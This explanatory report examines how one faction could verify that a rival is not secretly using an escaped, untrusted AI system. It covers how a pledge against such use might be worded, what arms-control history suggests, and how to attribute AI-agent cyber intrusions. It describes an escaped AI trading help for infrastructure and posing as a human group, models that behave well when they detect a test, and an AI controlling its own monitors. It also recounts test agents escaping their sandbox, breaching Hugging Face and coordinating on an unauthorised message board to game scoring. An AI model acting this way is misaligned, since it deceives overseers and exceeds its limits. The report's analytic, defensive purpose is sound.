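# Verifying That a Rival Faction Is Not Covertly Using Untrusted AI Assistance

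## What the pledge is and what a check must show

An AI system that nobody can show to be safe may offer to help each of two parties to a conflict. If they promise each other to refuse, each needs a way to find out whether the other has kept its word. This problem lies between arms control, intelligence work and AI safety. A faction is any organised party to a conflict or contest, such as a state, an alliance, one side in a civil war or a political movement. An AI system is untrusted if nobody has shown its aims to be safe and it may be pursuing goals of its own. The pledge is the factions' promise not to use such a system against each other, with or without a signed treaty. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the other side is keeping the pledge.

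Suppose two states, Red and Blue, are at war over a border province. An advanced AI system has escaped its developer's control, copies of it are running on servers nobody has located, and it has offered to help both governments. Both suspect it has its own goals, and they promise each other through a neutral embassy to refuse its help. Four months later, Blue has its best spring of the war. Its artillery hits Red's fuel depots within hours each time Red moves them, it opens an offensive in the one week when Red's air-defence crews are rotating, and its diplomats seem to know which of Red's allies is about to waver.

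If Blue runs a campaign well, it may have cheated, but it may also have a gifted new chief of staff, a spy in Red's transport ministry, or an ordinary commercial AI model that the pledge never mentioned. Red's own planning may also have been poor. If Red treats a well-run enemy campaign as proof of cheating, it will conclude after every loss that Blue cheated.

### Why a faction might take the help

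Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, described a bargain of this kind in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his scenario, a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, has taken control of the servers it runs on. It can copy itself elsewhere and offer its services. Its most likely customers are powers that have fallen behind in AI, and Shulman names North Korea, Russia and China, supposing that the United States and its allies lead. The AI wants physical infrastructure under its own control, such as server farms, and in return it provides technology that would let the customer catch up. The customer has little reason to trust the AI's long-term promises, but it can quickly check the benefits of some of what the AI provides. The argument for accepting is also pressing, because if this government refuses,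 the leading powers pull further ahead or somebody else takes the deal.

Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish, but suggested that the AI could get around this by posing as a human group, such as a crime syndicate that wants servers and cannot rent them openly. This complicates verification, because a faction could break the pledge without knowing it.

Shulman's historical parallel is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards were few, and most of the fighters who brought down the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it, whom the Spaniards later subjugated. The case shows that a faction can agree to such terms, but it is a single precedent, picked because the allies fared badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often factions would agree.

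Fear of losing is the plainer motive, and it already shapes how officials talk about AI they regard as legitimate. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls in September 2026 for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an earlier remark by CIA director John Ratcliffe that "we simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech". Neither official was talking about help from a rogue system, but a government that accepts some risk in peacetime to stay ahead will probably accept more when it is losing a war.

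A faction may also accept the AI's offer because it believes its rival already has the AI's help. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes the United States and China each treating the other as the obstacle to AI safety while both pursue a decisive advantage. Verification can give Red grounds for thinking that Blue is fighting without the AI, which removes one excuse for accepting the offer, though it cannot make Red any less afraid of defeat.

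Both sides would prefer that neither accepted untrusted AI help, because if both do, their gains partly cancel and a system with unknown aims has a foothold in each capital. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), states seeking influence are likely to commission the most powerful AI systems, and a system whose values do not match its programmers' could end up pursuing goals that no human wants. The paper also cites Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which found it hard to be extremely confident either that AI of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Shulman calls the great powers' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

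That description depends on what the leaders believe. A government convinced that the AI would eventually turn on it has no reason to accept its help, whether or not it has made a pledge. The temptation is strongest for leaders who think the danger is real but distant, or who expect to stop using the AI once they have won.

States have always taken help from allies with aims of their own, and an AI is in some ways one more such ally, but it may be harder to deter and harder to leave. A human ally has a population and territory that it does not want to lose, and its partners can threaten both. Shulman points out that an AI may care little about the destruction of individual copies of itself so long as some copies survive with the means to rebuild, in which case the usual threats would be much less effective. A faction also cannot count on leaving the alliance later, since by then the AI may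 control part of what the faction fights with.

### Four questions for the checker

Covert assistance is help from an AI system that the faction receiving it hides from its rival. When Red asks whether Blue has had any, it is really asking four things:

- Did Blue use AI at all?
- Which system did it use?
- Was that system untrusted?
- Did Blue's leaders authorise its use?

A yes to the first question leaves the other three open, because armed forces now use AI lawfully every day. According to Graham, more than two million people used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, in a single week of September 2026. At the start of that month, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that the platform was opening those models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. If an officer drafted a supply plan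 with an approved chatbot, a rival who found traces of AI in the plan would learn almost nothing about whether the officer's side had kept its pledge.

A recent hacking case shows how much the answers can differ. In early December, Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, relayed a New York Times account in which US officials said that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of government networks. The hackers used Artex, a tool that directs AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking many actions on their own. The officials could therefore say that AI took part and name the tool.

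Knowing which tool an attacker used does not establish which AI model it relied on. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that Artex contains no model and connects to outside ones, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The DeepSeek Flash models were the most common on the attackers' installations that analysts examined, but this general pattern does not show which model was used in a particular breach.

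Determining whether the system was untrusted is harder still, because an analyst can't read trustworthiness off a network log. Official approval doesn't settle the question either. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, but security testing doesn't establish what a model's goals are. No developer can yet establish that with confidence, so a strict reading of "untrusted" would cover nearly every advanced model, including those on both sides' approved lists. Factions that want a usable pledge will have to agree which systems it covers. They may also be wrong about their own systems. Shulman describes a government that receives favorable reports from its AI while the AI already controls the software meant to monitor it. Blue could therefore sincerely but mistakenly deny using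 an untrusted system.

It can also be hard to tell who authorised an operation. Artex's links to China do not prove that Beijing was behind an attack, because anyone can obtain the tool. A Chinese engineer wrote it, its users favour Chinese models, and the hackers in the December case have ties to China. But the FBI also connects it with financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, adds that the developer denied any responsibility for what others did with it. A minister may have ordered an operation, a colonel may have launched it without asking for approval, or contractors whom the state tolerates may have carried it out. It is also possible that no person ordered it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing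 platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

This part of the work is called attribution, which means establishing which AI system acted and which people, if any, authorised it. AI makes attribution harder. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that investigators have long recognised hackers by their coding habits, phrasing and working hours, and that AI-written code and messages can blur all of these. It also calls autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational". Artex has since made that judgement out of date, but the point about identifying hackers is stronger now than when the analysis appeared.

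The answers can come in any order. If Red intercepted a message from Blue's defence minister telling the staff to follow "our visitor's plan", Red would have strong evidence about authority but still wouldn't know who or what the visitor was.

### Why this is unlike counting missiles

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, ranks checks by difficulty, from a parent finding out whether a child has brushed their teeth to a state finding out whether a nuclear-armed enemy is keeping an arms agreement. At the difficult end, the information is incomplete and sensitive, and the other side may be hiding it. Harack puts AI near that end but still thinks verification is possible. However, the methods he finds most promising let a state prove something about computing that it admits to doing, whereas a faction with covert assistance denies having it.

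Nuclear arms control could rely on physical evidence that this problem lacks. A long-range missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew. Satellites can photograph silos, inspectors can count the missiles in them, and any missile above the agreed number is itself a breach. Software is easy to copy, and there is no physical object to count. After the developer of Artex withdrew its public code on 8 October 2026, the FBI reported that copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were still circulating. It also reported that by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, with many more probably out of sight.

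A missile treaty can work despite small errors in the count, because a state that hides five missiles out of a thousand gains little. But one hidden copy of an AI model could give Blue most of the advice it will ever need.

Who can observe a faction's use of AI depends on where the model runs. A provider, the company or body that runs a model for others, can observe how they use it. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone with suitable machines can run it without a provider seeing anything. Tracking computing power is of limited help to the checker, because a faction that accepts help from an existing AI does not need to train one. Training, the process that builds a model, takes very large amounts of computing power, but running the finished model, called inference, takes far less. The machines doing the inference may also be in a third country.

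AI assistance can be a page of text that a human signs. Pentagon officials have spoken openly of using AI to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, CNN) describes a document that circulated in the US forces during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act on it. The report was false and had been produced with the help of AI. An outsider would have seen armed forces responding to an intelligence report, with no sign of how it was written. Red faces the same difficulty if Blue's general copies out a plan from the AI and presents it as his own.

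In Shulman's version, the AI wants server farms and robots in return for its help. These take up land and draw power, so they could be easier for a checker to find than the help itself. But the AI might not receive them until late, and by then the faction could be too dangerous to attack, because Shulman expects factions allied with such an AI to reach that point very quickly.

For that reason, the usual measure of a check is detection probability, the chance of discovering a breach early enough to do something about it. A check also has a false alarm rate, the chance that an honest party shows the sign that the checker takes for cheating. Suppose Red treats artillery strikes within hours of a depot's move as a sign that its enemy is using the AI. If honest armies with good drones strike that quickly in one campaign out of three, the false alarm rate is about a third, and Red will often accuse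 an enemy that kept its word.

### Three settings

How much a checker can do depends on the access the two factions still allow each other. In open war, Red can't send inspectors to Blue's headquarters, so it has only what it can photograph, intercept, capture or steal, and whatever defectors tell it. Third parties may matter more than either army, since a provider in a neutral country might hold the only usage records.

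Armed rivalry with some agreed access is the setting closest to traditional arms control. The United States and China, whose presidents reached an understanding in November 2026, are the obvious example. The rivals can declare data centres, admit inspectors and exchange technical evidence such as attestation, a cryptographic or hardware-backed statement of which program ran on which machine. But Harack observes that states withhold information because an opponent could exploit the weaknesses it reveals. This is as true of states that comply as of states that cheat, so refusing an inspection is poor evidence of guilt. These tools also apply to computers that the other side has declared or that somebody has found.

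Factions inside a single state, such as a government and its opposition or two wings of a ruling party, share networks, AI providers and often a civil service. Evidence is therefore nearby, and courts, legislators or whistleblowers may expose it, but one faction may control the police and the investigators. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a head of state who relies on AI for strategic advice on seizing power and places AI systems loyal to one person in the military. It also considers a company chief who builds secret loyalties into AI systems. In such cases, the threat may be an AI that faithfully serves one person while everyone else believes it is a neutral public tool. The other factions would still have good reason to call it untrusted, because nobody has shown them whose aims it serves.

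A conflict can move from one setting to another in a week. When a rivalry turns into a war, the inspectors go home, and each side must judge the other's later conduct from the records it gathered before they left and whatever its spies can learn.

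## Writing a pledge whose breach could be seen

Red and Blue pledged to refuse the escaped AI's help, but they never defined what counts as help or how to recognise the AI. If Red captures a Blue laptop with an AI model on it, Red cannot tell from the pledge whether it has found a breach. The wording of a pledge determines which facts would prove a breach, so the work of verification begins when the pledge is drafted.

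The two governments had at least four options. An activity ban keeps all AI out of one named activity, such as choosing artillery targets. An approved list permits only the models named in an annex. A human-decision rule lets AI advise but requires a person to decide before anything happens. A computing cap limits how much computing capacity each side may run.

| Wording | Evidence that would prove a breach | Lawful conduct that looks the same | What it fails to cover |
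|---|---|---|---|
| Activity ban | An AI model, or its output, in the hands of the people or machines that carry out the activity | Fast work by skilled staff with conventional software | Every activity the pledge doesn't name, including those that feed the named one |
| Approved list | Files or usage records showing that an unlisted model did the work | The same work by a listed model | A listed model with hidden aims |
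| Human-decision rule | Logs or witnesses showing that a system acted with nobody's approval | A very quick human approval | Any AI advice that a person accepts |
| Computing cap | Undeclared machines, or declared ones above the limit | Civilian data centres and scientific computing | One model on a few machines, or on machines abroad |

An activity ban is the easiest pledge to investigate, because any AI in the named activity is a breach and Red needn't identify the system or judge its aims. But Blue also has to give up AI it has good reason to think harmless, and armed forces that have just given chatbots to millions of staff will probably accept that for only a few activities. If the ban covers target selection, but an AI in Blue's intelligence branch ranks Red's depots by importance and Blue's gunners then pick from the ranking by hand, Blue can argue that no AI chose a target. A careful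 drafter would state where the activity begins, for instance when a report on a possible target reaches the staff, and cover everything from there to the order to fire.

An approved list lets both armies keep their ordinary tools, and Red can prove a breach by showing that Blue ran something else. If the annex lists a family of models, such as DeepSeek, anyone can retrain an open-weight member of it and keep the name. Listing one exact file solves that problem, but developers release new versions so often that the annex would need constant amendment. A Blue unit that installed an update early would technically breach the pledge even though it had nothing to hide.

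The human-decision rule is the easiest for armed forces to accept, but it prohibits fewer covert uses of AI than the other rules do. An officer who approves 200 AI-proposed strikes in an hour complies with it, despite having an average of 18 seconds for each. The rule also permits any AI that only gives advice.

Some proposed treaties on AI development include a cap on computing power. A cap suits a promise not to build a more powerful AI, but it does little to prevent a faction from getting help from an AI that already exists, because a cap low enough to rule out running a single model would also shut down hospitals and banks.

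### Why AI resists arms control

States have faced this drafting problem before. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, to explain why governments managed to limit some weapons and not others. A state wants to know enough about its rival to detect cheating, but it doesn't want inspectors to learn so much about its own military that the rival finds out where to strike. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of the technology determine how sharply these needs conflict.

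Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Where integration is high, an inspector who comes to check one item will see much more than that item.

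Long-range rockets show how much it matters whether military and civilian versions of a technology can be told apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe credit this outcome more to the change in the rockets than to better spy satellites.

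Other technologies posed only one of the two difficulties. Navies use ships for everything, but a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on each side's own intelligence rather than inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, but nuclear sites are separate from the rest of a country's armed forces, so governments could let inspectors in without exposing much else.

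Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies that are both hard to tell apart and in wide use as a "dead zone" for arms control. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989 because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and neither side wanted the other to examine its spacecraft closely. Of the five technologies they put in this zone, only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

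AI was not among the 24, but Vaynman and Volpe expect it to fall in the dead zone, and applying their criteria one at a time supports this. A model is a file on a server whatever its purpose. Developers train one general model and sell it to both hospitals and defence ministries, so there is no military production line to watch. Deployment reveals little because the Pentagon's platform offers versions of commercial chatbots, and switching a civilian model to military work can be as quick as typing a new request. Integration is also high, so an inspector who read the usage records of Pentagon staff would learn about fuel stocks, leave rosters and war plans.

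The pledge between Red and Blue is even harder to verify, because the permitted and forbidden uses are both military. Red has to tell Blue's approved chatbot from the escaped AI when both might be drafting supply plans for the same officers.

Five technologies is a small sample, and one of them is the motor vehicle, which states may never have had much reason to ban. Vaynman and Volpe also say that politics and the balance of power affect the outcome. Their findings are still useful to a drafter. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the battlefield use of chemical and biological weapons, which was easiest to observe. Red and Blue could likewise limit an activity ban to something that a few people do on separate equipment, such as launching nuclear missiles.

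Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict behaviour involving AI than possession of it, though a victim could then respond only after the harm was done. Paying an AI is one behaviour worth restricting to prevent covert assistance. A clause could forbid either side from giving an AI the server farms and robots that the AI in Shulman's scenario wants.

### Looking for AI inside a weapon

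Another remedy for inspectors learning too much is to show them less. *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) describes how this might be done for a machine such as a military drone. The report, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was an early attempt to define the task. It defines AI verification as determining whether countries' AI and AI systems comply with treaty obligations, then focuses on the narrower problem of determining whether a machine contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could control.

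Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect a drone without reading all of its software, which many experts had assumed was necessary and which no air force would allow. The parts that matter to the treaty, such as the system that releases weapons, form a "verification zone" that inspectors may examine. The rest stays secret in a "quarantine zone" that inspectors assume contains AI. They then trace where the weapons system gets its orders. If an order to fire could come from the quarantine zone, the drone fails, because an AI might have sent it. The drone passes if orders can come only from a human operator along a path the inspectors have examined. A checkpoint between the zones could let a navigation AI pass on target coordinates while blocking any command to fire.

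Software can change the day after an inspection, so inspectors would also keep a hash of the code, a short string calculated from it that changes if anyone alters a single line. They can compare hashes on the next visit without holding the code itself. A quicker check is whether a component contains a specialised AI chip, although ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly. Mittelsteadt assumes a determined state could defeat any of these checks. The goal, borrowed from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, is to catch any militarily significant violation in time to respond.

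This would provide some evidence that a side is following a human-decision rule, at least for weapons that both sides are willing to open and, in many cases, redesign. But it would trace orders only as far back as the human operator. If Blue's operator fires at coordinates from a plan that the escaped AI wrote, the drone still passes inspection because every order traces back to a person.

### What "untrusted" could mean

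Drafters who want to forbid only untrusted AI have to define "untrusted." It could mean that a model is absent from an agreed list, that it has failed a test, or that nobody has tested it. These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose Blue's engineers have built a small model that translates intercepted radio traffic, the agreed list omits it, and they have never submitted it for testing. The model is untrusted under the first and third definitions but not under the second, because it has never failed a test.

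The escaped AI hasn't failed a test either, and nobody can make it take one, so a pledge that banned only models that had failed would exempt the system Red and Blue were worried about. A ban on untested models would cover it, but Blue could get around that ban by running a lenient test of its own. Only the list lets Red establish a breach without judging whether a model can be trusted. Once Red has answered its second question, which system it was, it can use the list to answer its third, whether that system was untrusted.

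Somebody still has to decide which models belong on the list. Testing is the obvious basis, but testers can only infer a model's aims from its behaviour. If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without a harmful act, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful acts is below about 3 in 10,000. An army that consulted the model 100,000 times a week could still get about 30 harmful answers a week. This estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way in service as it did in the test.

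Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is benign, because a model with hidden hostile aims has an incentive to behave well when it detects signs of a test. If testers think a model is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and they expect a benign model to pass 95% of the time and a hostile one 90%, a pass raises their confidence that the model is benign from 50% to about 51%. Inspecting the model's internals can't yet settle the question either. Mittelsteadt observed in 2021 that machine learning can produce software that even the most talented engineers can't decipher, and researchers have since learned to interpret only parts of a model's internal workings.

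Blue may also not know what it is using. The AI could pose as a firm of human consultants, as Patel suggested, or a contractor could sell Blue's army a planning tool without revealing which model it runs on. A thief could replace an approved model with an altered copy under the same name. The drafters therefore have to decide whether ignorance excuses a breach. If it does, Red must prove what Blue's leaders knew, and those leaders have a reason not to ask their contractors many questions. If it doesn't, a government that the AI has deceived has broken the treaty and has a reason to hide the discovery.

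Rivals will also disagree about each other's models. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, relays US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's argument that American labs must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. Beijing could make the same complaint, since the hacking tool Artex also works with American models. If each side could veto the other's entries, the list would probably be short and omit the models both armies most want. Red and Blue might do better if each listed its own models without needing the other's approval. The pledge would bar each from using any system it had not listed, and a government secretly working with an escaped AI is unlikely to list it. Blue could still list the AI under an innocent name, so the file behind each name in the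 annex would need to be checked.

### The Shenzhen understanding

The same Reuters report describes the closest thing to such a pledge between real rivals. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI. He worded it in three ways. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. He also said SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

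These are different rules. An AI that reordered ammunition by itself would break the first, which covers any military decision, but not the other two. Bessent's remarks leave open what makes an operation "major" and how much a human must do to be "involved". More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

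Suppose Red and Blue had signed Bessent's wording, and Red then asked its four questions. It would not matter whether Blue used AI, because the wording permits AI throughout the armed forces so long as a human takes part. It also would not matter which system Blue used, since there is no list, or whether anyone had shown that system's aims to be safe. The escaped AI could plan Blue's whole spring offensive, provided a Blue general approved it. Only the question about authority would matter, and even there the wording requires only a human, who might be a lieutenant acting without the government's knowledge. To prove a breach, Red would have to show that nobody took part in a decision, while Blue could always produce an officer who said he had. The understanding seems meant instead to stop machines from starting or widening a war by themselves, and it may help with that even without verification.

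Beijing's published account is less detailed, and neither of two reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentions an agreement on military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by 杨 and 王 (2026), says Trump proposed closer cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two governments did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could in time include military AI.

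China's silence doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after an earlier meeting in May, the White House announced that the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and Chinese statements did not confirm it. Four months later, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) included a similar point about Iran. Still, if the two governments later disagreed about what they had promised in Shenzhen, an accuser relying on Bessent's interview would be quoting only one party.

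The United States and China don't share a name for the technology. CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, reported the White House's statement in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". But in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American choice of term. This difference could matter a good deal in a binding text, because a party accused of a breach might argue that an ordinary model was not "super intelligence", so the promise never covered it.

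### The September channel

An agreement from September 2026 is better confirmed, because both governments announced it. After Xi's state visit to Washington, they said they would set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The published terms are sparse. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement as one page long with few details.

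In early November, Bessent said that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He also wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. A formal treaty looks some way off, since Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that Trump opposed global rules. The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

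Red and Blue could add a duty to an incident-reporting channel, which by itself forbids nothing. Each would promise to stop using any untrusted AI it discovered in its own ranks and to tell the other side within, say, 72 hours. A government that the AI had deceived could then report this without admitting a breach. If a defector showed Red that Blue's ministers had known for a month and kept quiet, Red could prove a violation without examining the model. Red would need evidence of what the ministers knew and when, which spies have long experience looking for.

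## Recognising AI agents in a rival's cyber operations

Suppose Red discovers that somebody has broken into the computers that track its fuel depots, which would explain how Blue's artillery knew where to aim. Red can study an intrusion more closely than anything else Blue does in the war, because much of the evidence is on Red's own machines and Red can examine it without anyone's permission. That evidence is mostly useful for judging whether Blue used AI at all, and much less useful for working out which system Blue used or who approved it.

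### What the victim can see

An intruder leaves traces such as login times, commands, programs and outgoing connections. Several patterns in these traces can point to an AI agent, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

Speed is the most obvious sign of an AI agent. An agent can read the result of one command and issue the next within seconds, and it can keep this up for days. Ordinary software is faster still, so high speed rules out a person at a keyboard but not a simple script. Investigators learn more by measuring how long the intruder takes to try something different after a failure. A script usually repeats itself or stops, and a person may need several minutes to think of another approach. If the intruder meets hundreds of unfamiliar errors and responds to each within seconds with a sensible new attempt, a model is probably involved, although a well-prepared team could have scripted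 many of the alternatives in advance.

Red needs to interpret the number of simultaneous actions with similar care. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that conventional automated attacks follow the same steps on every machine they infect, whereas an agent can adapt to each one. If Red finds the same commands on 50 machines at once, it has probably met a conventional attack. If it finds 50 different and competent intrusions, it may be facing agents or 50 skilled people, whom a state at war could well employ.

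Activity without breaks is weaker evidence of an AI agent. An agent can run around the clock, but three shifts of human operators or a program that runs on a timer would produce the same record.

Code written afresh for each target is stronger evidence of an AI agent, though not conclusive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware documented by Google in 2025 that prompted Google's Gemini model every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. But malware was altering its own code to avoid detection before language models existed, and a human programmer with a coding assistant can also write a new tool for every job.

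Coding errors can be more distinctive than good code. CSIS reports that two families of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption flaws specific to templates generated by WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Two teams are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently, though one may have copied from the other. Such a flaw is fairly good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person may still have carried out the attack.

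Malware may also contact a model while it runs, and the victim may be able to see the connection. CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described a case in *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (July 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the team received reports on 10 July of suspicious emails to government bodies from senders posing as ministry officials. The attachments contained a program called LAMEHUG. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues hackers' methods, says that LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's online service to query Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned one-line Windows commands for collecting documents and system information, and LAMEHUG ran them.

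Investigators could therefore name the exact model, which is about as much as a victim can expect to learn. But the attackers had written the requests in advance, and the model supplied only short commands that a competent programmer could have put in the malware from the start. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that AI did not make LAMEHUG meaningfully more effective or sophisticated. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a page from Ukraine's state communications security service (SSSCIP), CERT-UA linked the emails to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services, but only with moderate confidence.

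If Red found such a program on its network, it could prove that the attackers had used AI and breached any ban on AI in hacking. A connection to a model provider alone would prove much less, since office software makes such connections all day. An attacker can also avoid the connection by running the model on its own machines and sending only finished commands to the target.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

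The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of what Red could work out, because the company published its conclusions before it knew who was responsible, and the responsible party was identified soon afterwards.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had a log of more than 17,000 events. It reported many thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, and tools that appeared to come from a framework for security research. It didn't know which model the system used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

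On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards reduced when they escaped the test environment and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month. The other, an unreleased research prototype, did most of the work.

Without help from OpenAI, Hugging Face was right that AI agents had carried out the attack and that no provider's usage rules had restrained them, but both of its suggestions about the model were wrong. The prototype had never been available to outsiders, so Hugging Face had no samples of its work to compare with the traces. Red might be just as unfamiliar with an AI that had escaped its developer and was helping Blue.

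One person with a few scripts could work faster than the agents did, so speed did not give them away. Hugging Face published a much fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of fewer than three a minute. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives a count of 7,677 for the busiest day, which is still only about five a minute.

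The failures are more revealing. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and that Hugging Face stressed how quickly agents can replace a failed approach. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told her that the agent had made every destructive request to the company's cloud service as a dry run, a setting that simulates a command without carrying it out. A careful human intruder might do the same, but a saboteur probably wouldn't.

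Hugging Face also had evidence that Red might not get. While expelling the intruder, it recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used as a base, and it reconstructed the sequence of their actions from those logs. To get similar evidence, Red would have to capture or break into the equivalent machine on Blue's side, or persuade a neutral company to hand over its records.

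The company also used AI to investigate. An AI system that sorts security alerts first revealed the intrusion, although noze notes that several other tools had raised alerts that the company underrated during the attack. Commercial models refused to analyse the log because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A pledge that kept all AI out of cyber operations would therefore make breaches of the pledge harder to investigate, and Red and Blue would do well to exempt the analysis of intrusions.

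Hugging Face, the victim, could not establish some facts about the attack by itself. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack or said what kind of model was behind it. The company also could not have counted the agents reliably. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could count them because OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, access to internal records. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also concluded from the agents' written reasoning that they had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored. To Hugging Face, the theft of credentials and internal data would have looked much like espionage. The security writer Bruce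 Schneier observed that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the incident would have been an international crisis.

### How the five-day gap closed

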